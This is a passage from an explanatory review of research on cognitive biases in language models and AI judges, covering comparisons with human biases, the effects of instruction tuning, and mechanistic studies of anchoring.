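Koo and colleagues had other crowd workers judge pairs of outputs with some of CoBBLEr's biasing cues, and compared their judgments with those of Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The table shows the share of judgments that fit each bias, and also includes GPT-4 and the rate that random choices would give.

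| Bias | People | Vicuna | GPT-4 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the longer answer | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Following a made-up majority | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Favoring an answer with an irrelevant detail about its author | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Whether models are more biased than people on this test depends on the model. Vicuna followed the made-up majority far more often than people did, while GPT-4 never followed it. A judge that ignored the majority would still sometimes agree with it by chance, so a rate of 0 suggests that GPT-4 was avoiding the majority's choice.

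### Sorting the results

The table sorts these comparisons by direction and size. An effect can be in more than one group if it differs between models.

| Relation to people | Results |
|---|---|
| Same direction, similar size | Arguments against a wrong answer, for models not made by OpenAI; preference for longer answers in Vicuna, though neither group had much of one |
| Same direction, larger in models | Omission bias in moral dilemmas; arguments for a wrong answer; following a made-up majority, for Vicuna |
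| Same direction, smaller in models | Conjunction errors, for GPT-5 |
| Opposite direction | Arguments for a correct answer; following a made-up majority, for GPT-4 |

In WildFrame, models and people shifted in the same direction, but the correlations don't establish whether the shifts were the same size. The yes/no effect is larger in models than in people, and Cheung and colleagues treat the models' lean towards "no" as a bias that people lack. The label-swap experiments on AI judges measured only the models' shifts, so their results can't be compared with people's.

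Models were not consistently more or less biased than people across these results. Even within Palta and colleagues' experiment, with the same raters and questions, models moved as much as people, more than people or in the opposite direction, depending on the argument. The size of an effect in people is therefore a poor predictor of its size in models, although the direction is often the same.

### Biases that people and judges share

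Developers often check an AI judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, but people's judgments can be biased too. In a survey of 15 people, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that ratings of two pairs of equivalent prompts differed by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, though only one difference was statistically significant. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 369 people judging AI debates, found that manipulative styles of argument moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points overall. The researchers had preselected material that had moved at least one model.

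*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people at least about as well as that person does. The remaining people's answers stand in for the correct label, which is assumed to be unavailable.

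Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, extended this approach to datasets where different people labeled different items. Their test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if the evidence shows that agreement falls by no more than a small margin, which by default is a tenth of the human panel's disagreement, adjusted for the panel's size. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested, or in 95 with the best prompt for each model.

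Measuring agreement between a model and people can't detect a bias they share. Suppose half of a set of answers are good and half carry a fake citation, independently of quality. Three people judge mostly by the citation, accepting 90% of the answers that have one and 10% of those that don't. One model also judges mostly by the citation, accepting 95% and 5%. Another model ignores citations and judges quality correctly 95% of the time. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement in Omar and colleagues' main experiments. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

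| Panel | Accuracy of the third member | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50% | 0.64 |
| Two people and the biased model | 50% | 0.69 |
| Two people and the accurate model | 95% | 0.21 |

The margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036. With enough items, the biased model would pass and even raise agreement, while the accurate model would fail badly.

In Omar and colleagues' simulations, people and models see a true label with some random noise, and the researchers vary how noisy the model is. Closer agreement is then a sign of greater accuracy. The simulations don't cover cases where everyone makes the same error, in which closer agreement may only be a sign that the model makes that error more reliably than people do.

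Omar and colleagues designed the test for tasks where human judgment defines the correct label, and it is sensible for those tasks. But a developer who wants to know whether citations sway the judge has to measure the judge's bias score directly. In the example, the score would be 0.80 for the people, 0.90 for the model that passed and 0 for the one that failed.

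## Whether instruction tuning strengthens the biases

People write many of the example responses used in instruction tuning, and most preference training relies on people's choices between answers. Both stages could therefore pass human biases on to a model, making it more biased than it was before tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported stronger biases after tuning on three tests of human bias. A 2025 study by some of the same researchers traced most of the pattern to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

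### Decoys, sure gains and syllogisms

The decoy effect is a change of preference between two options after someone adds a third that nobody should want. In one question, Brand 1 is a phone that costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. The treatment version adds a decoy, such as a phone that costs $440 and has a rating of 50. The decoy is worse than Brand 2 on both price and quality, but it beats Brand 1 on quality. People who see such a decoy tend to move towards Brand 2, the target, although the decoy gives them no new reason to prefer Brand 2 to Brand 1. Itzhak and colleagues wrote questions like this about phones, frying pans, cars and real estate, and scored those with expensive targets separately from those with cheap ones.

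The certainty effect is an extra preference for outcomes that are guaranteed. The test has two versions:

- Control: a 20% chance of $4,000 (option A) or a 25% chance of $3,000 (option B).
- Treatment: an 80% chance of $4,000 (option A) or $3,000 for sure (option B).

The treatment multiplies both chances by four. If *u* is the value that someone puts on a sum of money, and winning nothing has a value of 0, then a preference for A in the control version means that

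0.20 × *u*(4,000) > 0.25 × *u*(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × *u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000), so A is also preferred in the treatment version. A cautious person can reasonably take the sure $3,000, but should then also choose B in the control version. People often switch from A in the control version to B in the treatment version. The bias score is the rate of choosing B in the treatment version minus the rate in the control version.

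The belief bias test compares arguments that have believable or unbelievable conclusions with control arguments that use made-up words, such as "All zint are thade." The 1983 experiment with students compared believable conclusions with unbelievable ones. One score is how much more accurate a model is on valid arguments with believable conclusions than on valid arguments with made-up words. The other makes the same comparison for invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In both cases, belief supports the right answer. But a model that handles familiar words better than made-up ones would also get positive scores, so the scores may overstate belief bias.

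### Scores before and after tuning

The table shows the bias scores. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are tuned successors of GPT-3, and text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning. Flan-T5 is a tuned version of Google's T5, and Mistral-Instruct is a tuned version of Mistral 7B.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheap target |
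|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

On the certainty and belief tests, every tuned model scored higher than its base model, although the rise from T5 to Flan-T5 on the certainty test was not statistically significant. The comparison with GPT-3 is less informative than the other two, because OpenAI didn't publish what else it changed between these models.

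The decoy results fit the claim less well. Flan-T5's score for expensive targets fell to −0.18, apparently because it already chose the expensive option nearly 100% of the time without a decoy, so adding one couldn't raise that rate. When the decoy was even more expensive than the target, Flan-T5 sometimes chose the decoy instead. More tuning also didn't strengthen every bias. When each prompt included one example, GPT-4 had a lower certainty score than davinci-003 (0.20 against 0.43) but a much higher decoy score for expensive targets (0.38 against 0.00).

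### When a score of zero is uninformative

A base model that can't do the task may score near zero whether or not it has a bias. This is a floor effect, and the GPT-3 row looks like an example of it. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that in the decoy test GPT-3 nearly always chose whichever option came last. They had used every possible order of the options, so a model that always picks the last one picks the target in 1/2 of the control questions and 1/3 of the treatment questions. Its bias score is

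1/3 − 1/2 ≈ −0.17

GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17. The certainty test has two options in both versions, so the same habit would give a score of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and GPT-3 scored 0.00. A model that called every argument valid would also score 0 on both belief tests, where GPT-3 scored 0.00 and 0.04. All five scores are about what we'd expect from a model that ignores the content of the questions, so we can't conclude from them that GPT-3 had no bias before tuning.

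Less extreme cases are also a problem. Suppose a model engages with the question in a share *q* of cases and otherwise answers from habit, which adds nothing to the score. If its bias score is *b* when it engages, its measured score is *q* × *b*. If *b* is 0.40, a base model that engages 10% of the time scores 0.04. If tuning raises *q* to 90% without changing *b*, the score rises to 0.36, which looks like a new bias.

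Researchers often deal with this by putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) does so because base models can't solve some complex tasks without them. Itzhak and colleagues tried examples that taught only the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Most base models' scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. Tuning evidently wasn't necessary for that bias. The other low scores are harder to interpret, because a model can learn the format of a syllogism question without being able to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

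The two groups of models also gave their answers differently. Tuned models wrote them out, but base models tended to write more questions instead, so the researchers compared how probable each possible answer was, correcting for answers that are likely whatever the question. In a small check, scoring the tuned models by probability gave similar results to letting them write, which makes it less likely that the difference in method produced the gap between the groups.

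### The same cues in plain text and in chat

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested the floor objection directly, using cues that point to a wrong answer, such as a user's remark, "I think the answer is B." They gave multiple-choice questions to six base models and their tuned versions, once in a chat format and once as plain text, which both kinds of model can read. The table shows how often a model switched from the correct answer to the one in the cue, counting only questions that both versions of the model got right without a cue.

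| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat, base | Chat, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In plain text, tuning made four of the six models significantly harder to sway. Only OLMo 2 became easier to sway, by a barely significant margin. In chat format, four models seemed to become much easier to sway after tuning, but their base versions answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in that format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers that a cue could change. For three of those four, the increase disappears or reverses in plain text. In a survey experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues, Llama 2 base models also generally reacted more to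 rewording than the versions trained with RLHF.

Tuning still matters in a chat interface, where three of the six base models almost never gave up a correct answer. Very little tuning was enough to change this. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no such cues. On questions where Meta's own tuned version had followed the cue, the newly trained model chose the wrong answer 86% to 94% of the time in chat format. A version that other developers had tuned on 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. Even without training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. A model can apparently learn to follow cues in chat just by learning how to answer in a chat, without any examples of people deferring to each other.

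### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), the second study, compared the influence of the base model with that of the instruction data. It started from T5 and OLMo, two open models whose scores had moved in opposite directions on two tests during tuning. T5's scores had risen on both, while OLMo's had fallen from 0.00 to −0.13 for certainty and from 0.04 to −0.32 for belief on valid arguments. On invalid arguments, both models' scores had risen, OLMo's from 0.00 to 0.53.

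The OLMo results are a counterexample to the simple claim that tuning makes models more biased in the human direction. OLMo's score of −0.32 means that it accepted fewer valid arguments when the conclusion was believable than when the words were made up. Belief bias can't explain this. Both of OLMo's belief scores would make sense if tuning had made it answer "invalid" more often when an argument was about real things.

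OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu 2, a collection of dialogues between users and assistants, while T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The opposite changes could therefore have come from the base models or from the data. To separate the two, Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset, a design they call cross-tuning. They repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples, giving 12 new models in addition to the two originals.

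They tested the models for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' set. A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with 32 dimensions, so that models with similar biases are close together. The question is whether the models group better by base model or by instruction data. One measure of this is the silhouette. For each model, it is

(*d*₂ − *d*₁) / max(*d*₁, *d*₂)

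where *d*₁ is the average distance to the other models in its own group and *d*₂ is the average distance to those in the other group. An average near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means that the grouping hardly matters.

Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028 and random grouping gave 0.014. Only grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. Base model also gave the higher value in a finer analysis that used separate scores for each scenario (0.066 against 0.034 for instruction data), but there the instruction data had a significant effect too.

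The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low silhouette. Two models with the same base were only about 11% closer together on average than two with different bases. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was about 4%. The averages over three seeds show how much this varies between biases:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
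| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief, valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias depended on the base model and hardly on the instruction data, while loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, depended on the data. Changing the base model made a bigger difference than changing the data for 18 of the 32 biases, a smaller one for 13, and an equal one for the other. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise. For example, OLMo trained on Tulu had status quo scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds. I therefore read the study as evidence that pretraining has the larger influence on average, but not that instruction data is unimportant.

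The training method may also have favored the base model, since lighter tuning may have left more of its behavior in place. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5 trained this way on Flan scored 0.10 on valid arguments and 0.19 for in-group bias, compared with 0.50 and 0.90 for the original Flan-T5.

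As a check, they analyzed six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. Grouping the models by base model again separated them better than grouping by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. This makes LoRA a less likely explanation for the main result, although six models is a small sample. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the design can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of pretraining text.

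### How both findings can hold

The first study compares models before and after tuning. The clustering in the second study compares tuned models with each other, so it can't show whether tuning raised their scores.

If tuning multiplied a base model's tendencies by five, a model with scores of 0.08 for framing and −0.04 for certainty would end up with 0.40 and −0.20. Another with scores of −0.06 and 0.05 would end up with −0.30 and 0.25. Comparing each model before and after tuning would show much stronger biases after tuning, and comparing the tuned models with each other would show that the base model determines which biases they have.

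OLMo's score on valid arguments went from slightly positive to strongly negative, so tuning can't have simply amplified it. The base model may have had a tendency that the test missed because of a floor effect, or tuning may have created one. Different tuning can also affect the same base model differently. Suggested answers and similar cues swayed Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B clearly less than they swayed Tulu 3, which other developers built from the same base.

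Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division between pretraining and tuning for a simpler kind of bias. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, they asked models 4,442 questions such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and called a model biased on a question if one answer made up more than 65% of its replies. They then put the question into 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the answer persisted. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of questions with a dominant answer rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after instruction tuning and 51.5% by the end of training. The share where the answer also persisted in the new scenarios rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so most of the biases that tuning added depended on the exact wording of the question.

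### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning is only the first step after pretraining, so a difference between a base model and a finished chat model may come from a later step. Gupta and colleagues tested the last step of two open training pipelines, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. In this step, developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The researchers measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer it pointed to. This effect grew by 0.01 to 0.12 in 12 of 13 comparisons with the model from just before the step. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, whose weights barely changed in that step.

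The content of the training data can matter more than the type of training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a preference for harmless options in two 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. In the Instruct version, the preference appeared with direct preference optimization, which used data that ranked chat responses. The Think version went through the same stages, but its data ranked the quality of reasoning, and the preference never appeared. Other biases hardly change across stages. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the overall stereotype score of a small OLMo 2 model stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 from instruction tuning through the later stages.

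These experiments test how models answer questions or choose between options, not how they grade other models' work. Laubrock's experiment on spotting AI-written texts is closer to grading. In that experiment, models that had given the stated percentage too little weight mostly gave it too much after instruction tuning.

### Tuned and untuned judges

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) compared a base model with its tuned version on a real judging task, deciding whether research proposals in machine learning were methodologically sound. The standard was the ratings of conference reviewers, who had seen the finished papers. The study used an ordinary prompt and a strict one, which told the judge to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 35B, with sensitivity and criterion calculated from the acceptance rates.

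| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals accepted | Weak proposals accepted | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary | 92.5% | 81.0% | 0.56 | −1.16 |
| Tuned, ordinary | 92.8% | 80.8% | 0.59 | −1.17 |
| Base, strict | 3.4% | 1.3% | 0.40 | 2.03 |
| Tuned, strict | 17.2% | 10.7% | 0.30 | 1.09 |

With the ordinary prompt, the base and tuned judges were equally lenient. This is good evidence, at least for this model, against the idea that models approve weak work mainly because tuning taught them to be agreeable. A floor effect is an unlikely explanation, because the base model could do the task about as well as the tuned one. But the base model's pretraining text may have included many instructions and answers, which would make it a poor stand-in for an untuned model. The strict prompt moved the base model's threshold further than the tuned model's, so on this task tuning made the judge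 less sensitive to the wording of its instructions.

A different kind of tuning seems to have made judges more biased. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Most are language models tuned further for this purpose. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of them with seven chat-model judges, five of them from 2026. All the judges chose between pairs of answers, using Ye and colleagues' data with some additions. The main measure was the share of verdicts that changed when a cue was added, minus the share that changed when the researchers sent the same prompt twice. The subtraction removes the random variation that counts as bias in the robustness rate. A judge counted as biased on a test if this excess was clearly above 5 percentage points.

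Each of the eight decision models was biased on three to eight of the 12 tests. All of them changed too many verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and five were swayed by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. None of the five chat models from 2026 was biased on either test. The chat models did worse on one test, where all five penalized a better answer for having extra padding, compared with three of the decision models.

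Many of the decision models were also biased against answers with citations. Adding a made-up citation to the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. An experiment that put citations only on worse answers would have missed this bias and made the models look more accurate. Because all the citations were fake, and some were implausible, this bias may have been partly reasonable.

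The best evidence on tuning comes from two decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, which their developers built from Qwen3.8 27B, one of the chat models in the study. The claim about a majority changed 6 in 100 of the chat model's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. But tuning isn't the only difference. The chat model wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while the decision models received the request in a different form and gave their verdicts as probabilities instead of text. Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't separate these causes. Asking the chat model for a one-word verdict, and reading the probabilities of "A" and "B", would show how much of the gap remains without the explanation.

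Decision models and the 2026 chat models still tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. In a statistical model of these changes, the prompts' effects on the two kinds of judge had a correlation of 0.95. The cues also mostly affected close calls. Excluding emotional rewrites and citations on the better answer, they reversed 30% of the verdicts that decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could therefore send uncertain verdicts to a second judge, but this wouldn't help against emotional language, which also reversed confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

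## What happens inside a model when a bias appears

A model and a person can give the same biased answer for different reasons. With an open model, researchers can look for the reason directly by reading the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, or by changing some of them and running the model again. Much of this work is about anchoring, because psychologists have two detailed explanations of anchoring in people.

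### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards values that seem more plausible and stop too soon. Someone who starts from 65% on the United Nations question might stop at 45%, the first value that doesn't seem too high.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility, in 1997. They argued that asking whether the share is above 65% makes people consider whether it could be 65%. This brings to mind facts that fit a high number, such as how many African countries they can name, and these facts are easier to recall when they make their estimate. Incentives and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring, which is easier to explain if the process is automatic than if people stop adjusting too early. Both explanations may be right in different cases.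 For instance, people asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest seem to start from 100°C, a number they supply themselves, and adjust downwards.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and a feed-forward network processes the information at each word separately. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. The two explanations predict different things about this process:

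- If models adjust insufficiently, there should be an early internal estimate near the anchor, which later layers or written reasoning move towards the answer the model would otherwise give. The final estimate should lie between the two.
- If selective accessibility is at work, the anchor should change which facts about the subject become active. A comparison question should matter a lot, and an unrelated number should matter much less.

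A model could also do something simpler, such as copying the number, as GPT-3 often appeared to do in Jones and Steinhardt's test.

### A hundred unfamiliar questions

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built the SynAnchors test set. They wrote a few seed questions and had DeepSeek-R1 generate more. They discarded questions that they couldn't verify or that models could probably already answer, looked up the true values, and repeated the process. For example, they preferred a question about how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter to one about its height.

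The final set has 60 comparison questions and 40 questions with unrelated numbers. In a comparison question, the model first classifies a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, as higher or lower than the anchor, then estimates it in the same conversation. The other questions begin with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

Most models answered each comparison question 100 times per anchor, but Qwen3 235B gave only 30 answers per question because of the cost. A question counted as anchored if the high-anchor and low-anchor answers differed by a statistically significant amount and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For unrelated numbers, the answers had to differ significantly from those given without the number, and by more than 20% on average.

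| Model | Anchoring index | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
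| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6. Six models scored in or just above that range, and five scored below it. Larger models mostly had lower scores. The two reasoning models had the lowest, but this doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because they differ from the others in size and training and may have stored more of the answers. Running Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off would have been a better comparison.

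The scoring also used the absolute value of the anchoring index, so a model could score high even if its estimates moved away from the anchors. For unrelated numbers, any large and consistent change counted. Those results show that an irrelevant sentence can change a model's estimate, but not that it moves the estimate towards the number.

### Attempts to remove the effect

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two of the models. The table shows the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

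| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Helpful background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Request to rethink the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrasting the last layer with a low layer | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Contrasting the last layer with a higher early layer | 38.5% | 38.0% |
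| Setting independent criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

With about 100 questions, a change of two or three points amounts to only two or three questions. The background facts may have made Llama worse by supplying new anchors. In one example, the model was told that the UK has 27.8 million households before it estimated how many pieces of plastic packaging they throw away.

The most successful remedy was an instruction to work out how the model would judge the quantity without a reference value, write down the reasoning and then answer. On comparison questions, this cut the share of anchored answers from 38% to 19% for Llama and from 43% to 34% for Qwen. But the share rose for both models on questions with unrelated numbers. Insufficient adjustment could explain the improvement, since the model did more work before answering. Selective accessibility could also explain it, since the instruction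 may have brought up facts that didn't fit the anchor.

### Following the anchor through the layers

To find out where the anchor has its effect, Huang and colleagues used a method called causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They ran each prompt three times:

- The first run was normal, and they saved the activations.
- In the second run, they added noise to important words, including the anchor, to disrupt the answer.
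- In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation.

The answer depends on an activation if restoring that activation brings the output probabilities back towards those of the normal run. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they mattered less than the words naming the subject of the final question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it arises early in the model's processing.

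This evidence is fairly weak. It comes from ten questions, all of which had already shown anchoring in that model. The early effect could also reflect how attention works. Once attention has copied the anchor's information to later words, restoring the activations at the anchor makes little difference, even if the bias arises in later layers. And if the early layers were responsible, one might expect contrasting them with the last layer to have helped more than it did.

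In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, one of which was the anchor. The prompt also mentioned the anchor in a sentence about a slot machine. For a better control, they replaced the number in that sentence with a string of Xs. The main measure, *m*, was the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor's option.

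They ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated influence on *m*. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the activity in the top-ranked connections and replaced everything else with activity from the anchored prompt. The share of the anchor's effect that this undid is

(*m* with connections kept − *m* anchored) / (*m* control − *m* anchored)

A value of 1 means the kept connections restored the unanchored result. For low anchors, keeping the top 5% of connections gave 0.92 in the Qwen2.5 7B base model, but only 0.41 in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Random sets of connections scored much lower overall.

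The important connections were in early layers in Llama but in middle and late layers in Qwen, so the early-layer result doesn't hold for models in general. Low and high anchors mostly involved the same connections. Tuning changed which connections mattered most, even though pretraining appears to have more influence than tuning on which biases a model has. When Owusu and colleagues used the tuned Qwen's top 5% of connections in the base model, the value fell from 0.92 to 0.29.

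This is good evidence that particular connections carry the anchor's influence, at least in Qwen. But the anchor was one of the options, so a model could have favored it just by matching two identical numbers. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that results from such methods also depend on the choice of prompts and measure.

### Dividing the influence among parts of a prompt

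*Anchors in the Machine* measures a model's output probabilities rather than its internals. These probabilities can show a shift that a single written answer would miss. For each prompt, the study calculates how likely the model is to give each answer from "0%" to "100%", then averages the answers weighted by these probabilities. On a question about South American countries in the United Nations, Gemma 2B's average was 23.4% after an anchor of 10 and 52.1% after an anchor of 65, which gives an anchoring index of 0.52.

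The study also estimates how much of the result is due to the anchor, using the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from the 1960s. The prompt has *n* parts, and *v*(*S*) is the log-probability of an answer when only the parts in *S* are present. The anchor's Banzhaf value is its average effect over every combination of the other parts:

*β* = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [*v*(*S* with anchor) − *v*(*S*)]

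The table gives invented log-probabilities for the answer "60%" after an anchor of 65.

| Other parts present | Without anchor | With anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.0 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Request for an estimate | −5.0 | −4.6 | 0.4 |
| Comparison question | −6.5 | −6.3 | 0.2 |
| Both | −4.8 | −3.2 | 1.6 |

If the prompt contains only the anchor and the request for an estimate, the Banzhaf value is the average of the first two rows, (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. With the comparison question as a third part, it is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.6)/4 = 0.6. In the complete prompt, the anchor makes "60%" about five times as likely (*e*^1.6), but a Banzhaf value of 0.6 corresponds to a factor of only 1.8. The average is lower because it includes prompts that nobody would write, such as a comparison question with the number missing.

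The real prompts had four parts, so the study needed 16 versions of each. It averaged the anchor's Banzhaf value over all 101 possible answers, then compared the high anchor with the low one. This average isn't a good measure of the pull towards the anchor. Suppose the high anchor raises the log-probability of "65%" by 2 and lowers those of 20 small answers by 0.1 each. The estimate rises, but the average change is zero. This may be why GPT-Neo 125M's estimates rose with the higher anchor in all ten main tests while the anchor's average Banzhaf value fell in eight of them.

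### Reading and changing activations

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used existing tests to look for judgment biases, order effects, social stereotypes and survey response biases inside Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations which of two kinds of prompt the model was given.

In the first version of the *CogBias* experiment, only one kind of prompt contained a warning against bias. The probes were over 99% accurate even in the earliest layers, because they could simply detect the warning. The second version therefore used two similar pieces of advice. For judgment biases, one described mental shortcuts as usually efficient and reasonable, and the other warned that they can cause systematic errors. The probes' average accuracy was still 97.8%.

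The new probes may have the same problem as the old ones, because the two pieces of advice still use different words. Even if a model ignored the advice, its activations would probably still reveal which version it had read. High accuracy therefore shows that the model represents the advice, but not that the probe has found a bias.

The next experiment changed the activations. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations under the two kinds of advice, which gives a direction *v*, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering:

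new activation = old activation − *α* × *v*

At the best settings, the learned directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but random directions worked about as well. In Llama, the learned direction lowered the share by 12.1 percentage points for judgment biases, and random directions lowered it by 11.1. For response biases, random directions did slightly better (14.5 points against 13.0). None of the eight comparisons between learned and random directions showed a significant difference. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked nearly as well on the others.

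Changing the activations therefore changed the bias, but apparently by generally disrupting the model. Disruption can lower a bias score without improving judgment, since a model that gave the same answer to every question would show no anchoring. In preliminary tests, accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, fell to zero once *α* reached 1. The larger reductions in Llama's biases came at *α* values between 1.6 and 3.0. *CogBias* reports almost no loss of ability in Llama across 25 benchmarks, but that result is for an *α* of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%.

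### Which results support a causal claim

All of these methods except probes change something and observe the effect, so they can support causal claims, but about different things:

| Evidence | What the researcher changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The anchor in the prompt | The anchor changes the answer |
| Attribution to prompt parts | Which parts of the prompt are present | A part affects the answer, on average over the combinations |
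| Intervention on activations | Activity inside the model | Particular activity carries the anchor's effect |

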